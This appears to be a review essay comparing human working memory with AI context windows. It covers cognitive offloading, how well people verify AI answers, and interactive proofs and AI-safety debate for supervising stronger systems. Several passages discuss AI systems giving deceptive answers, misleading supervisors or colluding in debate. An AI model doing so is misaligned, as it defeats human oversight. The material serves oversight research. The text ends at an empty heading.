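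Agents can also divide work among subagents, each with its own context window. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 can run engineering projects for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents. With a million tokens each, a thousand subagents could hold a billion tokens, but no single model would attend to all of them at once. The lead agent works from the subagents' reports, so it can connect two halves of a clue found by different subagents only if both halves appear in those reports.

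### Human memory tests for language models

Researchers can give language models the standard tests that psychologists use to measure working memory in people. The most thorough comparison is *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open models from 2024, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. The researchers worded the instructions in 30 ways, because a model's score can depend on the phrasing, and took the human figures from earlier research.

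| Test | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat digits in order | about 7 digits | 99% to 100% correct with 50 digits |
| Repeat digits in reverse | about 5 digits | 0% to 83% correct with 15 digits |
| Remember digits while checking sums | 53% | 92% to 99% |
| 2-back | 91% | 68% to 89% |
| 3-back | 75% | 67% to 85% |
| Card sorting | 77% | 12% to 32% |
| Name the middle letter despite misleading neighbours | 93% to 96% | 40% to 60% |

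The 50-digit result is less impressive than it looks, because the model has the whole list in its context window when it answers, whereas a person hears each digit once and has to keep it in mind. The model is copying the list, which a person could also do from a sheet of paper.

The same person could also easily read the list backwards. But Qwen2 7B never reversed 15 digits correctly, and Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the six models, failed about one time in six. The models had the digits available but could not reliably do this simple task. In every family, the larger model did much better. The models' n-back scores were closer to people's. All six scored below the human average on 2-back, and two scored above it on 3-back.

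The models did worst on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how well people adapt when circumstances change. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which one counts, and learns after each card only whether the choice was right. After 10 to 15 cards the rule changes without warning. This version had 102 cards and six stretches with a constant rule. A player who kept to a rule while it worked and tried another as soon as it failed would make at most two mistakes in each stretch and get at least 88% right. People get about 77% right. The models got no more than 32%, about what they would have got by picking one of the three rules at random for each card.

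People who do badly on this test often stick with the old rule for too long. The models rarely did, because they had never worked out the old rule. Even when the instructions explained a good strategy, the best model scored only 52%.

De Langis and colleagues also tested a few reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. This helped a lot with the misleading letters. The ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B got 47% of the difficult cases right and the reasoning version got 91%, though it wrote several hundred tokens about a problem that people solve in half a second. Writing helped much less with the cards. Qwen3 8B got about half of them right at best, and some of the models wrote 30,000 tokens without reaching an answer.

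Newer models do much better on at least some of these tests. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were close to perfect on all ten, including reversed digits and n-back. In one task, they read that Alice lived in New York and later that she had moved to Boston, and had to keep track of who lived where. In another, they read recipes in which each product was an ingredient in the next, and had to say how to make a particular object. People found these tasks hard. On ordinary digit span, they averaged 6.9 digits, while every model repeated 20 without a mistake.

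Part of the improvement may come from easier tests. Wang and colleagues included Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and it also scored near the top, so their versions were probably easier than those of de Langis and colleagues. Wang and colleagues did not test card sorting, but a model that scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules of unfamiliar games, would almost certainly notice when the sorting rule changes to shape. The weakness that de Langis and colleagues found was real in 2024, but it is not a good reason to expect the same weakness in models from late 2026.

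### Eliav's effective context span

These comparisons work one task at a time. Eliav wanted a single scale and converted human reading into tokens. The result is the "effective context span", the amount of text that a person reads and understands well enough to use under everyday conditions. The formula is

span = S × R × C

where S is the time in seconds that a person spends reading one document, R is the reading speed in tokens per second, and C is a factor for comprehension.

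A meta-analysis of 190 studies found that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words per minute. At 1.33 tokens per word, that is about 5.28 tokens per second (238 × 1.33 / 60).

Eliav based the reading time on measurements by Gloria Mark, who studied how long office workers look at one thing on a screen before switching. The average was 150 seconds in 2004 and 47 seconds between 2016 and 2020. Eliav then guessed how often people return to the same document, and settled on a total of 1,515 seconds for 2004 and 284 for 2026. The comprehension factor is meant to allow for rereading. Eliav set it at 2.0 for 2004, assuming that people with time to reread took in twice as much, and at 1.2 for 2026.

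For 2004, the formula gives a human span of 1,515 × 5.28 × 2.0, or about 16,000 tokens. For 2026, it gives 284 × 5.28 × 1.2, or about 1,800 tokens. Grok's span of two million tokens is about 1,100 times the 2026 human span.

The reading speed is the same in both years, so the whole ninefold fall comes from the two inputs that Eliav assumed. Mark's data stop in 2020, and she regards the 47 seconds as a new equilibrium. Eliav calls both inputs modelling estimates and tries six sets of values for the comprehension factor. The gap between people and machines stays large in all six, but they all assume that reading time has shrunk to 284 seconds. With both inputs at their 2004 values, the span for 2026 would still be 16,000 tokens.

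Even with perfect data, the formula would measure habits rather than memory. A lawyer who switched off the phone and read a contract for three hours would have a span of about 68,000 tokens, with the same memory as on any other day. Eliav's figure of 1,800 tokens is about 1,350 words, which is far more than people can hold in working memory at one moment. It is also far less than they can understand over time, since people routinely follow novels a hundred times as long.

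Eliav also warns that the comparison uses a maximum for machines but an average for people. A fair comparison of habits would use the amount of text people usually give a chatbot, which is far less than a million tokens.

### Why tokens and chunks have no exchange rate

A better conversion would start from Cowan's four-chunk estimate of working memory, but a chunk can be anything from a single digit to a whole proverb, so four chunks could be four tokens or several dozen, depending on the person. The number of tokens per chunk would also change as that person learned.

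Miller found that memory span is not a fixed number of bits. Using bits to convert between tokens and memory span would therefore give a different answer for every kind of material, even though engineers can work out how many bits a token carries.

Wang and colleagues tried to give models a human-sized memory by letting them read the material, store up to four labelled notes and answer from the notes alone. This brought the models' digit spans much closer to human ones, but it did not make Claude Opus 4.6 any more humanlike at answering questions about a Wikipedia article. Four notes were not equivalent to four human chunks, because a note could be a free-form summary, and four summaries probably held most of what the model needed. The models also often dropped the end of a list of digits, which people seldom do.

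The size of a context window measures only how much an AI system can hold, like the number of papers that fit on a desk, whereas working memory also limits how much a person can combine at once.

People and models can still be compared on the same problem. Researchers could give a model the graphs from Halford's experiment, where people failed at five variables, and keep adding variables until the model failed too. Both limits would then be measured in variables.

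## Experiments on notes, search and other outside aids to memory

Outside the laboratory, people seldom have to rely on working memory alone. They write shopping lists, set alarms, search their email and ask chatbots what a long document contains. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. According to *Individual differences in cognitive offloading*, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert defined it in 2016 as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task. Examples include writing down a phone number and tilting your head to read a crooked sign. In experiments, outside aids almost remove the limit on how much information people can store. They help much less with combining that information, and when an AI system combines it, people often miss the system's mistakes.

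### Can a notebook be part of a mind?

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They counted the notebook as part of Otto's mind because he uses it as Inga uses her memory. Their argument holds only if Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its entries automatically.

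Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that thinking can depend on something without that thing being part of the thinking. A cook can't fry an egg without a stove, but the stove isn't part of the cook. They added that human memory works quite differently from a notebook. Clark answered that these differences don't matter as long as the information in the notebook guides Otto's actions the way memory would.

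People tend to see their external memories as part of themselves, according to *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*. But notes and biological memory work differently, and the differences matter for supervision whether or not notes count as part of the mind. Suppose Otto writes on page 3 of his notebook that the museum closes on Tuesdays, and on page 40 that he is meeting a friend there next Tuesday. Inga, who relies on her own memory, might notice the clash while doing something else. Otto would have to happen to read both entries. Trusting notes automatically is also a poor habit for someone whose job is to check an AI system.

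### What people gain and what they forget

In some experiments, reminders reduced memory errors tenfold or more, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* reports that people like reminders so much that they generally use them more than is optimal.

*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) found that people worked more efficiently when they looked information up instead of memorizing it, but remembered less of it later. The 172 participants copied an arrangement of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another, but could see only one window at a time. They could memorize several pictures before switching, or go back to the original for almost every one. For half of them, the original took two seconds to open. This delay made them switch less and memorize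 more at a time. They copied less efficiently than the others but did better on a surprise memory test afterwards.

In a follow-up experiment, offloading still harmed memory when people knew their memory would be tested. But when people had to offload as much as possible, those who knew about the test avoided almost all of this harm. Offloading seems to free some mental effort, which people can put into learning if they try to.

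Saving information can help people remember other material. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, people who saved one file before studying another remembered more of the second, unless they had reason to think saving was unreliable. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) replicated the benefit in three experiments.

The best-known drawback of outside memory aids is the "Google effect", which Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported in 2011. People typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements recalled more of them afterwards than those who believed it would save them. People who expected to have access later were better at remembering where to find the information.

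The effect's reputation for failing to replicate comes from a different experiment in the same paper. People answered trivia questions and then named the colours of words. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colours of words such as "Google", supposedly because they were already thinking of looking up the answers. A large replication project found no such slowdown in 2018. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (Hesselmann, 2020) didn't find one either, and its data from 89 people fitted no effect five times better than an effect.

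The memory result has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found it in two experiments, but only after a practice round had shown people that saving worked. *Internet use, users, and cognition* also found better recall of statements that people thought they had lost, whether or not the researchers told them to remember. The size of the effect is less clear. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons and found a moderate average, but individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. The comparisons also mixed memory with outcomes as different as brain activity and people's confidence in their own intelligence, so the average is a poor estimate of the effect on memory.

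Losing the connections between facts could be worse than forgetting a saved fact, which does little harm while the file is at hand. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* (Magen and Tomer-Offen, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 40 students, who typed a list of 48 words in random order, six from each of eight categories. Half of the students knew they would have to recall the words without the list. The others expected to have it, as in two earlier rounds, but didn't get it. In both experiments, those who had expected the list recalled fewer words and fewer categories. They were also less likely to recall words from the same category together.

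Earlier studies by Lu and colleagues found that people who offload still remember the connections between items, but their lists had only 10 to 15 words on a single theme. Real files are more like the longer list. An auditor who saves 48 findings as they come in may not notice that six concern the same supplier. Magen and Tomer-Offen advise people to build the connections into their notes, for instance by sorting a shopping list into fruit and dairy products. But sorting takes effort, which people tend to want to save when they are making notes.

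All these experiments were short, so they can't show whether years of offloading also wear away people's skills, as Eliav suspects.

### What search supplies

At the average speed of 238 words a minute, reading the 750,000 or so words in a million tokens takes

750,000 / 238 ≈ 3,150 minutes ≈ 53 hours

or more than six eight-hour days without a break. By the end, the reader would have forgotten most of the beginning.

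If the answer is in one place, search lets a person skip nearly all of the reading. A 188-word paragraph takes about 47 seconds to read, whether it comes from a pamphlet or a library. For a question such as "How much notice must the landlord give?", search therefore makes up for almost all the difference in storage between a person and a model.

People using search still have to work out what to ask. Suppose one document about a new hospital wing specifies that the ward doors lock when the power fails, and another specifies that the sprinkler system cuts the power during a fire. Each rule is sensible, but together they could trap patients in a burning ward. Someone who searches for what the doors do in a power cut will get a correct answer and move on. To find the problem, they would have to ask what could cut the power, and nothing in the passage about doors prompts that question.

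Checking everything against everything else is hopeless. If the million tokens consist of 1,000 passages, the number of pairs is

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

Comparing every pair among 1,000 passages would take about 1,390 hours, or 35 working weeks, at ten seconds a pair. If a problem appears only when three passages are combined, there are 166 million combinations to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows, for conference schedules, that random checks can have known error rates. But if just one pair conflicts, someone who compares 1,000 pairs at random has only a 1 in 500 chance of finding it.

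A model with all 1,000 passages in its context window might notice the conflict. The person can then check it by reading the two passages, about 1,500 words, in a little over six minutes. If the model reports that there are no conflicts, however, the person would have to read the whole collection to confirm it.

### Search results or AI explanations

People who want to check a claim can read the relevant passages themselves or have an AI system read them and explain what they imply about the claim. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches in an experiment with 80 online workers, 16 in each of five groups. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people try to write statements that fool others, and checking each one required at least two separate sentences from Wikipedia.

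One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, much like search results. A third group instead saw the claims with a short explanation that GPT-3.5 generated from the same paragraphs, including a verdict. The remaining groups saw either explanations for and against each claim or the paragraphs together with the single explanation.

People judged 74% of claims correctly with explanations and 73% with paragraphs, compared with 59% when they saw only the claims. They took 1.0 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.5 with paragraphs. Accuracy with the two aids differed when the researchers separated the claims GPT-3.5 had judged correctly from those it had judged incorrectly.

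| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and AI explanation | 87% | 43% |

A wrong explanation left people worse off than no help. Many said the explanation had sounded convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. Showing people arguments for both sides removed most of the harm, but also much of the benefit. Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not reliably help, although people spent 2.7 minutes on each claim and so had probably read some of them.

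The groups were small, and GPT-3.5 is very weak by current standards. It was right about 78% of the claims. If people's habits stayed the same, explanations would give better results than paragraphs whenever the AI was right with a probability p such that

0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

which works out at p above about 0.70. Today's models would usually clear that bar, so on average explanations may now be the better aid.

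But it's unclear what the person contributes. GPT-3.5 alone would have scored 78%, four points more than the people who read its explanations. They caught about a third of its mistakes but also rejected 13% of its correct verdicts, which were far more numerous. If the AI were right 98% of the time and people rejected its right and wrong verdicts at the same rates, they would score only 86%. People would probably trust such an AI more, which would raise their score but make them even less likely to catch its rare mistakes.

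For about one claim in nine, search found only part of the necessary evidence, even though the claim itself indicated what to look for. The ten paragraphs contained at least some of the evidence for 93% of the claims but all of it for only 81.5%. Reading ten paragraphs of 188 words takes almost eight minutes at normal speed, so people who spent two and a half minutes must have skimmed.

Later experiments mostly confirm the danger of explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. People took 46 seconds per answer with the whole article, 33 with three relevant paragraphs and 25 with an AI explanation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the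 answers when they should have accepted about 70%. Those averages imply that people caught roughly 40% of the wrong answers with explanations, compared with about 75% with the article and 80% with the paragraphs.

This experiment was a somewhat unfair test of explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had asked that AI to justify every answer, right or wrong. It still objected to some answers. A real checking tool should do better, although a system acting to mislead its supervisor would behave much like this one.

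How well each aid worked also depended on the kind of answer. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, all three aids worked about equally well. For lists and summaries that drew on several parts of an article, people judged answers significantly better with the full text than with an explanation. Results with the paragraphs fell in between and were not clearly different from those with the full text. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the idea that short aids help people more with storing information than with combining it.

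*CANDY* (2025) reports contrary evidence. It tested people on Chinese misinformation, comparing groups by education level and by the dates of the claims. People with a language model outscored those with web search in six of eight comparisons, and the largest gap was 79.3% to 68.7%. People with both aids did best in all eight, so Si's finding that combining them gave no benefit may not hold generally.

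There is also a good case for letting AI gather the evidence while people judge it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore had people judge those sentences while showing them different parts of the AI's work.

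Search results and selected quotations raised people's accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict, which people did not see, was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better if the verdict was right, but worse than unaided people if it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the AI's verdict was used where it was confident and a majority vote of people with evidence was used for the rest. This was higher than the AI or the people achieved alone.

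By a later round, the raters had become better at the task and the quoted evidence no longer helped them. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, now made them significantly worse. An aid that suits beginners can therefore hinder experienced supervisors.

### Whether people look at the evidence

Most chatbots that search the web now attach links to their answers, but few people use them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), participants hovered over ChatGPT's references about 22% of the time and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of any system tested. They were still satisfied with the answers.

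Links in AI answers deserve suspicion. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a government-funded service meant to answer questions about the European Union before a referendum. Experts objected to at least one source in over a third of the answers based on web search, usually because the source was untrustworthy or irrelevant. Readers could not have identified these answers from the quality of the writing.

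People use evidence more when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims to check, with an AI verdict and two source documents that opened on the same screen. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful aid. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance in this experiment, and people often used the documents to spot misleading explanations.

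The task may have encouraged this caution, because people had to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Two documents are also much easier to read than ten paragraphs from different articles. Still, the result suggests that designers can reduce over-reliance by making the evidence easier to check.

Labels seem to have less effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people in which confidence scores and source labels slightly changed first impressions of a chatbot. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. In interviews, some people took "85% confident" to mean that 85% of the answer was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant the system had already checked everything for her.

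### Diagrams, tables and summaries

Nobody has to compare raw passages if a good diagram, table or summary can turn them into a few chunks. This is the best reply to the arithmetic above, and for diagrams it is sometimes completely right. Herbert Simon used a simple game to show why. Two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to have three that add up to 15 wins. It is hard to play in one's head. But the numbers can be arranged in a square:

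| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every set of three that adds up to 15 now forms a row, a column or a diagonal, so the players are playing noughts and crosses. They can look for a line instead of adding three numbers, which saves them part of the integration. But the square is useless if the winning total changes to 16, and someone who already knew which relation mattered had to design it.

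Tables also make some problems easy to find and leave others hidden. An organizer checking a conference of 1,000 sessions for double-booked rooms could compare all 499,500 pairs of sessions. If a computer sorts the sessions by room and starting time, any overlap will show up between neighbours in the list, so the organizer needs at most 999 comparisons, which take less than three hours at ten seconds each. The sorted table will not show that a speaker is due in two rooms at once. To find that, the organizer has to sort by speaker. Neither version shows that a speaker who uses a wheelchair is due in a room up a flight of stairs, unless someone thought to add a column for it.

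Some relationships between variables are too complicated for a picture to help much. Halford's participants had bar graphs in front of them and still did no better than chance with five interacting variables.

Summaries can cover anything, including relations that nobody foresaw. If an AI system cut each of the 1,000 passages to a tenth of its length, a person could read the result in a little over five hours. But the reader can find a conflict only if the summaries keep both of the details that conflict. If each important detail has a 90% chance of being kept, both will be kept 81% of the time. The summary of the hospital documents might well leave out the sprinklers' effect on the power supply, because it seems like a minor technical point until someone considers the doors.

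The system could look for conflicts first and then summarize what it found. Anyone can keep "The safety documents are consistent" in mind, but a reader who wants to check it has to go back to the documents, because the sentence contains none of their details. A chess master who remembers a castled king as one chunk, by contrast, knows which pieces are in it and can examine them when something looks odd.

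Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reported in 2025 that people who learned about a topic from an AI summary developed shallower knowledge than people who followed ordinary web links, and later gave sparser advice on the topic. This happened even when both groups saw the same facts, perhaps because the people who used links had to put the facts together themselves.

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with help from an AI system. Good answers from the AI raised their accuracy by up to 35 percentage points. When the researchers made the AI give deceptive answers, accuracy fell by 29 points for short videos and 33 for long ones, mainly because people relied on the AI instead of watching the video. Depending on the condition, only 8% to 16% of people asked the AI and then checked its answer against the video.

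## Theory of how a limited checker can test a stronger reasoner

People who accept an AI system's answer without looking at the evidence have no protection when the answer is wrong, but the evidence may be far too long to read. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have developed ways for a weak checker to test the claims of a much stronger reasoner without repeating its work. These methods work best when one error causes many possible checks to fail, or when somebody can show the checker where the error is. Nearly all of them fail when there is a single error that nobody can locate.

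### Interactive proofs

Suppose a friend says that two pens are different colours, but you are colour-blind and they look identical to you. You can hold them behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask your friend whether you did. If the pens differ, your friend will be right every time. If they are the same colour, your friend can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers, you can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though you can't see the difference.

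This is a simple interactive proof, a kind of test that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined in the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier asks it questions before accepting or rejecting the claim. The verifier should accept true claims from an honest prover and reject false claims with a high, known probability, whatever the prover answers.

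Rusins Freivalds had already published a similar test in 1977 for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the product combines a row of one table with a column of the other. Suppose an AI system claims that A × B = C for these tables:

```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  51 |
```

The bottom right entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, so the claim is false. To test C without working out the whole product, the verifier tosses a coin for each column to get a list t of zeros and ones. It then multiplies t by B and the result by A, multiplies t by C, and compares the two answers. For t = (1, 1), Bt is (11, 15), so A(Bt) is (41, 93), but Ct is (41, 94). There are four possible lists:

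| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

Half of the lists expose the error here, and at least half always do, however large the tables. For any wrong entry in C, the lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the coin for that entry's column. Switching that coin changes A(Bt) and Ct by different amounts in the row with the error, so the two results can't be equal for both lists in a pair. A false product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and five rounds with fresh coins with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%.

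For tables with a thousand rows and columns, five rounds take about 30 million additions and multiplications, compared with two billion for the full product. The prover has to hand over C before the verifier tosses the coins, because if the prover knew that t would be (1, 0), it could put wrong numbers in the second column without being caught.

Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, no matter how long that takes. Computer scientists call the class of these problems PSPACE. It includes perfect play in Go, if the number of turns is limited.

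The result doesn't carry over to questions that depend on human judgement, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*. Shamir's method needs an exact mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for a lawyer's opinion of whether a clause is fair, so the verifier can only ask the lawyer. There is no general shortcut, because if the conclusion depends on every one of the lawyer's opinions, the verifier has to check them all.

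Chen and colleagues offer a shortcut for checking conclusions that a small fraction of wrong judgements can't change. Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 complaints and reports that most are about late deliveries, and that this would be false only if it had misjudged at least 500 of them. If it had, a person who checked 60 complaints at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. They argue that because people make mistakes, no conclusion should depend on a few of their judgements. That is reasonable for complaints, but less so for the long legal contract they use to introduce the problem, since one bad clause can ruin a contract.

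### When the checker makes mistakes

A computer will carry out Freivalds' test correctly every time, but a tired person may not. Zhang and colleagues therefore built human mistakes into their theory of how a person can question a language model. Three probabilities describe each round:

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. For Freivalds' test, it is 1/2.
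- c is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly.
- a is the lowest probability that an honest model supplies what the person needs for the check.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person bungles. The probability that it passes a round is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after every passed check. They reject the claim as soon as a check fails, and accept it when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that they are willing to take. If K passed checks are enough to reach that score, two guarantees follow:

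Pr(accept a false claim) ≤ δ

Pr(accept a true claim) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

The person therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever answers the model gives. The person is sure to accept a true claim only if, in every round, the model gives a usable answer and the person checks it correctly, so each extra round increases the risk of rejecting a true claim.

Suppose the person makes a mistake in 2% of rounds of Freivalds' test and the model's answers are always usable. Then q̄ = 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. For a 5% risk, the score has to reach 20. It is 14.8 after four passed checks and 29 after five, so the person needs five. A true claim passes all five about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

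| Rounds | False claim passes, at most | True claim passes, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.12% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 67% |

Rejecting a claim at the first failed check seems stricter than necessary, since a sensible person would repeat the check first. If their mistakes were independent, a true claim would then survive five rounds 99.8% of the time, while a false claim's maximum chance of surviving would rise only from 3.5% to 3.8%. Repeating the check wouldn't help someone who had misunderstood it, though.

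Zhang and colleagues also compare several small checks with one large one. They assume that

c = f × e^(−ℓ/r)

where f grows with the effort that the person puts into the check, ℓ is the load (how much they have to read and keep in mind), and r grows with their expertise. In their example, someone with a fixed amount of effort to spend checks the product of two tables with 20 rows and columns. They want to accept no more than 5% of false products and reject no more than 10% of true ones.

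Under the model, a person who works out the whole product has only a 93.8% chance of getting it right, so a false product could pass 6.2% of the time. Five rounds of Freivalds' test lower that to 3.3% and accept at least 91.1% of true products, which meets both targets. Four rounds would accept too many false products, and six could reject too many true ones.

The advantage of small checks depends on the numbers the researchers chose. The full multiplication also met both targets when they halved its load. Small checks are better only if they are easy enough to make up for the reduced effort on each one and the extra chances to make a mistake. Nobody has measured whether that is true for people.

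In the simulations, one language model questioned another about its answers, and no human took part. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 graduate-level science questions and accepted 67% of its correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. Haiku chose its own questions and did not use the checks that the theory requires. The results therefore can't confirm the theory, but they are a good reason not to rely on questioning alone.

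### When a random check rarely finds the error

Freivalds' test is powerful because one wrong entry makes at least half of the possible checks fail. But if a conference schedule puts a speaker in two places at once, only the check of those two sessions will show it. When a schedule must meet J requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random finds the problem with probability 1/J.

Zhang and colleagues work this out for a conference with ten sessions. Each session needs one check that its speakers and room are available, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions needs two, one for a shared room and one for a shared speaker, making 100 requirements. An organizer who carries out 90% of checks correctly and accepts a 5% risk needs 332 passed checks. Under the strict rule, a flawless schedule would have less than a one in a trillion chance of passing all 332. If the organizer follows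 hunches four times out of five and checks at random the rest of the time, the number of passed checks needed rises to 1,663, because checks based on hunches aren't guaranteed to find anything.

Checking all 100 requirements once would be better, and a computer could do it instantly. But a person can't check millions of items that each need human judgement, so they need someone who knows where to look.

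### Debate as a search for the disputed step

A second AI system could check the first, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The two systems argue in front of a human judge, who decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, an AI system, claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many there are in each half of the range. Her opponent, Bob, picks the half where her count is wrong, and she then has to split that half the same way.

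| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Since the counts for the two halves must add up to the total she is defending, a false total means that at least one of those counts is also false. With a billion numbers, about 30 splits would be enough, and the judge would still test only one number.

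Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with limited time could decide any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect debaters. Their result, unlike Shamir's, still holds when the judge must consult a person whose reasoning nobody can describe exactly. That makes debate a natural candidate for supervising AI.

Debate also suits people with limited working memory. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who can follow only three of a debate's 100 statements at a time, and argue that such a judge would still be powerful in theory. The judge may not need to understand the subject. If both sides agree that an object is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that there is only one of each, the judge can conclude that there is only one such object without knowing what the terms mean. But the dispute has to break down into steps this small. Debate would not help the judge check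 a step that depends on thirty facts at once.

Debate could help with the hospital whose ward doors lock when the sprinklers cut the power. If one system reports that the safety documents are consistent, a second can win by showing the judge the passages about the doors and the sprinklers. If the second system finds no conflict, that is some evidence that none exists, provided the two systems are about equally capable and aren't colluding. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on these conditions. Debate also depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues left for experiments to test.

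"AI Safety via Debate" reports only a small experiment, in which a computer program acting as judge had to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its answer, so making debaters commit early seems to matter a great deal.

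The judge would have to read remarkably little, according to Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*. In their version, Alice writes out a whole computation in which each step combines two earlier results, and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. For a computation of s steps, it takes log₂ s bits to say which one. The judge then looks at the result of that step and its two inputs, so the total is at most

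log₂ s + 3

This comes to 23 bits for a million steps and 63 for a billion billion. Most of those bits only locate the single step that the judge checks. But the calculation assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find Alice's mistake.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops that assumption and still needs only a bounded number of human judgements, however complicated the systems' work becomes. But it requires a debater to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own route to the answer is short. The debaters would then have to explore a few branches of an argument that nobody has written out in full.

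### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

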